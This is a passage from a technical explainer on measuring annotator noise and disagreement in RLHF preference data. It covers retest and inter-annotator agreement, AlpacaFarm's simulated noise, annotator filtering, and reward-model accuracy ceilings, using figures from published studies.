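The order of the answers helps identify changes of mind. Someone who learns something between the second and third answers might choose A, A, B, B, while someone who makes random errors is as likely to choose A, B, A, B as A, A, B, B. If errors are independent, a third of the four-answer sequences that split evenly between A and B will switch only once. A much larger share would suggest that people had changed their minds, and a much smaller share would suggest that they were deliberately alternating.

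Learning can reduce the noise in a person's choices without changing what they want. Their third and fourth answers then agree more often than their first and second, and the developer has to decide whether β should describe an inexperienced annotator or an experienced one. The same choice arises with the players of the Ochs game, whose estimated β rose with practice.

To separate lapses from difficulty, a developer can repeat questions that have an obvious answer. If the lapse rate is small, the share of these repeats that get a different answer roughly equals the lapse rate. With the 10% lapse rate that Christiano and colleagues assumed, the most obvious pair would give 90.5% agreement. Answers to the six easy or dominated questions in Agranov and Ortoleva's first part imply a lapse rate of about 1.2%. Their participants were students answering short questions for money, and annotators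 who read long answers for hours may lapse more often.

The lapse rate also affects the conversion. At 80% agreement, the log-odds are 2.06 with no lapses. If 10% of answers are lapses, the remaining answers must be more reliable to produce the same agreement, so their log-odds are 2.59.

### Repeats in annotation data

Few preference datasets for language models allow these checks. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the most widely used ones rarely ask the same person to rate the same output twice. The PRISM cases they examined do not give a retest rate, because they chose those cases for being inconsistent.

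Their data on PluriHarms come closer to a retest. They found three pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words, and compared the harm ratings that the same person gave to both prompts in a pair. The two ratings differed by at most 15 points out of 100 in 70.8% of 281 cases, by 16 to 30 points in 12.5%, and by more than 30 in 16.7%. Some of the differences may be reactions to the wording.

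If each rating contained a normally distributed error, then given the share of differences above 15 points, only about 3.5% would exceed 30 points. The observed share is almost five times as large. The annotators seem to have rated most prompts fairly consistently and a few very differently, as would happen if they made small errors most of the time and had occasional lapses. A single β for each person would misrepresent both the small errors and the lapses.

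Ghafouri and colleagues suggest adding a small set of repeated items to annotation projects. For comparisons, a developer could learn more by asking about 50 pairs four times each than about 100 pairs twice each. Both designs take 200 answers, but only the first can show whether difficulty varies between pairs.

Repeating a question measures the random part of an annotator's error but misses any part that stays the same, so even perfect retest agreement would not mean that the answers were right. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who consistently reads "helpful" as "informative" will agree with themselves. So will an annotator who always prefers the longer answer or gets the Linda problem wrong every time.

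### Adding a scale anchor

Repeated choices alone do not distinguish someone who chooses carelessly from someone who is indifferent between the options. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2023) ranks people by whether their repeated choices fit a coherent preference, without estimating utilities. Under this method, someone who splits every choice evenly counts as fully rational, because a person indifferent between all the options would choose the same way. Adding random slips to a person's choices lowers the paper's rationality index at first but raises it once the slips are frequent enough.

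With a scale anchor, an even split between options known to differ in value indicates a low β. A calibration task supplies the reward difference, and dividing the log-odds by that difference gives an estimate of β. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues instead estimated each student's utility curve from 20 lottery pairs that they did not repeat, then compared the consistency of the repeated choices with the predicted differences in utility. This keeps the answers that set the scale separate from the answers that measure the noise.

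Retest agreement can also give the log-odds needed to compare β between two annotators who share a reward. If one agrees with themselves 80% of the time on a pair and the other 60%, the first has a β about 2.1 times as high. Averaging agreement over many pairs before taking the ratio would reintroduce the error caused by some pairs being harder than others.

A developer training a language model can group repeated pairs by the difference in reward that the reward model predicts. Suppose retest agreement is 60% where the difference is about 1, and 78% where it is about 2. These rates imply choice log-odds of 0.96 and 1.94, so β is about 1 in the reward model's units. If the log-odds did not grow with the predicted difference, either the reward model would be poor or a single β would not fit.

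This estimate can be higher than the β that best explains the original comparisons, because differences in taste, like Carla's, lower that β without making anyone change their answer when asked again.

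## Inferring noise from agreement between annotators

In few datasets does one person answer the same question twice, but in many, several people answer some of the same questions. Developers often report inter-annotator agreement, how often two different people give the same answer to the same question. If everyone shares one reward and one β, a second person's answer is as informative as a second answer from the first person, so the retest formula still applies. An agreement rate of 73% then means that each person picks the favoured answer 84% of the time, because 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. The log-odds of picking that answer are 1.65, and converting them to β still requires a scale anchor.

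### Different tastes can produce the same rate

Suppose nobody makes mistakes, but 84% of people always prefer answer A and 16% always prefer answer B. Two people chosen at random both pick A with probability 0.84² and both pick B with probability 0.16², so they also agree 73% of the time. Mixtures of noise and differing tastes can give the same rate.

| Population | Two people agree | One person asked twice agrees |
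|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 84% of the time | 73% | 73% |
| 88% favour A and 12% favour B, and each picks their favourite 95% of the time | 73% | 90.5% |
| 84% always pick A and 16% always pick B | 73% | 100% |

Asking more people this question once each would not distinguish these populations, because a new person picks A with probability 84% in all three. But the difference matters to the developer. A language model should always give answer A if the choices of B are mistakes, but if they are preferences, always giving A leaves 16% of users with the answer they like less.

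Majority voting does not resolve the ambiguity either. In the summary comparisons collected for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), individual labelers agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common answer among three labelers agreed with them 77% of the time. Differences in preference alone could produce a similar increase. If labelers and researchers never made mistakes and 83% of them preferred the same summary, individuals would agree 72% of the time, and the majority of three would agree with a researcher about 78% of the time.

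### Published agreement rates

The most cited agreement rates come from two 2022 papers. One of them, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models and used a team of about 40 contractors to label the data. The labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate, unscreened group agreed 77.3% of the time.

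Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that researchers and crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons. They called this agreement poor and suspected that the sample was worse than the rest of their data. The two groups may differ in noise, so the implied choice rate in the table may not describe either group exactly.

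More recent agreement rates are not much higher. *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data, reports nearly 80% agreement between people on 300 samples, against a reference range of 60% to 75%. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports 61.65% when crowdworkers gave one overall preference. The table converts these rates by assuming that all annotators are identical and all pairs are equally hard.

| Source | Agreement | Implied rate of picking the favoured answer | Implied log-odds |
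|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labelers | 72% | 83% | 1.60 |
| InstructGPT, training labelers | 72.6% | 84% | 1.63 |
| InstructGPT, held-out labelers | 77.3% | 87% | 1.90 |
| Bai and colleagues, researchers and crowdworkers | 63% | 75% | 1.13 |
| *Safe RLHF*, one overall question | 61.65% | 74% | 1.05 |
| *TaP*, people | about 80% | 89% | 2.06 |

These agreement rates depend on the questions as much as on the annotators. *HREF* (2024) collected four labels for each of 1,752 pairs and checked each person's label against the others. Agreement averaged 67.0% but ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task. In the study of summaries, the researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, 80% on the easiest, and 95% on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion can settle what counts as a good summary, so the 95% rate is weak evidence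 of how noisy their independent judgements were.

The wording of the question matters too. When *Safe RLHF* asked separately about helpfulness and safety, agreement rose from 61.65% to 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. People who agree on which answer is more helpful and which is safer can still disagree on which quality matters more. A developer who estimated the rationality coefficient from the 61.65% figure would count that disagreement as carelessness.

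High agreement can also come from shared mistakes. In *TaP*, language models acting as annotators agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, which implies log-odds of at least 2.9, but models trained on similar data may share biases that raise their agreement.

### AlpacaFarm's simulated noise

Some researchers add noise to simulated labels to make them resemble human ones. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced crowdworkers with language models so that researchers could test training methods cheaply. Labels from a single GPT-4 prompt matched the majority vote of three people 65% of the time, almost as often as another person's did (66%). People agree with a majority vote more often than with one another, so if all response pairs are equally hard to judge, 66% agreement with a majority of three corresponds to about 62% between two people.

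GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, but its labels were far more consistent. Dubois and colleagues measured this by comparing a label with the majority of three other labels from the same source. Human labels differed from the majority 35% of the time, and labels from the GPT-4 prompt 10%. The researchers therefore used 13 simulated annotators, built from three language models with different prompts, to imitate differences between people, and reversed 25% of the labels at random to imitate each person's own inconsistency.

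AlpacaFarm chose its 25% reversal rate by testing 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% and keeping the lowest rate that produced over-optimization, not by deriving it from an agreement rate. In over-optimization, which had also occurred with human labels, the trained model's reward keeps rising while people (or simulated judges) start to like its answers less. The 13 simulated annotators differed from the majority 26% of the time without reversals and 43% with them, and the human rate of 35% is about halfway between. If all pairs were equally hard, reversing about 12% of labels would have matched the human rate.

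Dubois and colleagues reversed 25% of labels by replacing half of all labels with coin flips. This is a lapse rate of 50%, five times the rate Christiano and colleagues assumed. Even if every simulated annotator preferred A, only 75% of the labels would be for A, and a plain Bradley-Terry model would fit a reward gap of no more than 1.1.

Adding the noise changed which training method looked best. With consistent GPT-4 labels, best-of-N with 1,024 answers seemed much better than reinforcement learning. With human labels, reinforcement learning did better, beating a reference model, Davinci003, in 55% of comparisons against 51% for best-of-N. The noisy simulator reproduced the over-optimization seen with human labels, and its ranking of methods closely matched the human ranking (rank correlation 0.98, or 0.94 counting only the models the researchers trained themselves). In a further test,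 the 13 annotators without reversed labels did not produce over-optimization, while a single GPT-4 prompt with reversed labels did, so the reversals caused most of the over-optimization.

The noise also made the resulting models worse. People judged each model against Davinci003:

| Labels used for training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 44% |
| Noisy simulated labels | 43% |
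| Consistent GPT-4 labels | 50% |
| Human labels | 55% |

Part of the seven-point gap between the two kinds of simulated label may come from the weaker language models among the 13 annotators. Dubois and colleagues recommend the noisy simulator for comparing methods and a single consistent annotator for training a model that people will use.

The tuned drift penalties also fit the earlier account of reward scale. Dubois and colleagues chose a penalty of 0.02 for human labels and 0.002 for simulated ones, and note that the right value depends on the scale of the rewards. Noisier labels produce smaller reward gaps, so they need a weaker penalty, though other differences between the two sets of labels may have contributed.

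### Separating noise from disagreement

Asking the same people the same question again gives the most direct evidence. For any pair of options, retest agreement exceeds the agreement between people by twice the variance, across people, of the probability of choosing A. In the first population in the earlier table, everyone has the same probability, so the two rates are equal. In the others, retest agreement is higher because people differ. Agreement between people therefore cannot exceed retest agreement, provided that both rates come from the same people and questions.

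*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to repeat comparisons of chatbot answers after three days. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. This is below the 73% agreement between different InstructGPT labelers, which would be impossible if both figures came from the same questions and people. When people had called an answer only "slightly better", they chose it again in 17 of 29 comparisons (59%), compared with 34 of the other 46 (74%). The sample is small, but it suggests that noise alone could explain much of the disagreement about close comparisons.

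*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) keeps only pairs with at least two independent labels and trains a set of reward models to reproduce the share of people who chose each answer. If 84% of people choose A, this preserves the 84–16 split, which a majority vote would erase. When three annotators each independently pick A 84% of the time, their majority picks A 93% of the time, so training on majority labels raises the log-odds of A from 1.65 to 2.6. However, the split does not show whether the 16% were careless or had different tastes.

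To tell whether annotators disagree because of noise or because their tastes differ, a developer can group pairs by a feature such as length. Suppose many annotators each compare ten pairs of a long and a short answer, and the long answer wins 84% of the time overall. If everyone has the same preference and the same noise, about 99% of annotators will choose the long answer at least six times. If instead 16% of annotators always prefer the short answer and the rest always prefer the long one, 16% will never choose the long answer. A model can use such patterns by giving each group of annotators its own reward function and inferring each person's group from their answers. This requires a record of who gave each answer, and the model will still mistake a consistent error for a taste.

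Researchers can also read the answers and look for reasons why annotators disagreed. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. After setting aside pairs on which nobody had a strong preference, they found that people favoured different answers in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They sorted the causes into ten categories, and a disagreement could have more than one cause.

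| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |

They conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator error, but their evidence is too weak to establish this. Four identical annotators who each picked the favoured answer 84% of the time would fail to agree unanimously on about half of all pairs, so frequent disagreement does not rule out noise. None of the ten categories covers annotator mistakes, although people may miss errors in a response. Almost any two answers also differ in length or format, so a researcher can usually find a reason for a disagreement that would have vanished if the annotators had answered again. Combining this method with a retest would show which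 of these reasons persist.

The study's finding about reward models holds whatever the cause of the disagreement. On HelpSteer2, a model trained on combined labels to predict scores gave the two answers in a divided pair scores that differed by 1.22 points on average, not far below the 1.57 for pairs without dissent. Zhang and colleagues then trained models that predict a distribution of rewards for each answer. These models distinguished divided pairs from agreed ones better, scoring 0.16 higher on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

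### Filtering annotators by agreement

Developers often use agreement to decide whose answers to keep. Dubois and colleagues tested 34 candidates on 25 questions on which most of the researchers had agreed, and hired the 16 who matched the researchers' answers more than 70% of the time. OpenAI set a soft threshold of 75% agreement with its researchers for the InstructGPT labelers, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026).

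Such a filter is useful because it can remove people who click at random, who match the reference answers about half the time and whose labels carry no information. But a short test sorts people imprecisely. With 25 questions and a threshold of 70%, a candidate whose true agreement rate is 75% fails about 27% of the time, and one whose true rate is 60% passes about 15% of the time.

A longer test would not stop the filter from removing minority views. Carla, the careful annotator from the earlier example whose preferences differed from the group's on a quarter of the pairs, matched the group's preferred answer 73% of the time, so she would fail a 75% threshold. A careless annotator with the group's tastes and half her β would match that answer 82% of the time and pass. *Balancing Quality and Variation* found the same problem in spam filters.

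Bai and colleagues selected crowdworkers by the quality of their writing and chose not to filter them by agreement, hoping that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be worth as much as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset. That choice could explain their low agreement rate, but they did not run a filtered version for comparison. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators improves a reward model.

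Coyne argues that the right choice depends on the annotators' role. If they stand in for the designers, for example by applying a company's content policy, disagreement with the designers is an error and a filter makes sense. Agreement is also a reasonable check if annotators report facts, such as whether a response contains a false claim. If they represent the preferences of a population, or have been given authority to decide how a system should behave, there is no reason to expect them to agree, and Coyne advises against using agreement to validate their work.

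Developers can filter out careless judgements while keeping minority views by using tests that do not depend on agreement with the majority. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dropped 151 of 972 judgements because of incomplete answers, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. Retests serve the same purpose, since an annotator who consistently holds a minority view would pass them.

### Agreement as a ceiling for reward models

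Developers also use agreement rates to judge reward models. The InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they were trained on 72.4% of the time, almost exactly the rate at which those labelers agreed with each other. Even so, the models may have had room to improve.

A reward model can match annotators' answers more often than annotators match each other, because agreement compares two noisy answers while the model's prediction need not be noisy. If each annotator picks the favoured answer 84% of the time on every pair, two annotators agree about 73% of the time, but a model that always predicts the favoured answer is right 84% of the time. The agreement rate equals the highest accuracy a model can reach only if annotators are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. For example, if they are unanimous on 46% of pairs, they agree 73% of the time, and the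 best model is also right 73% of the time. For other mixtures of easy and hard pairs with 73% agreement, the highest accuracy lies between 73% and 84%. If the disagreement reflects taste, a model that knows who is answering could do better still.

The comparison is still a useful benchmark because it shows whether a reward model predicts a person's choice about as well as another annotator would. When the InstructGPT researchers trained reward models on four groups of labelers and tested them on a fifth, accuracy fell only from 72.4% to 69.6%. Individual tastes therefore contributed little to the models' accuracy, although the labelers had all passed the same screening.

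Bai and colleagues found that their largest reward model, though trained on crowdworkers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, as one would expect if the model averages many noisy labels. They also checked calibration by comparing predicted choice probabilities with observed ones. The model trained only on helpfulness was very well calibrated, while the one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident. Good calibration means that the model's reward gaps match the pooled choice rates, but if 84% of annotators choose answer A, a perfectly calibrated model gives A a probability of 84% whether the other 16% made mistakes or had different preferences.
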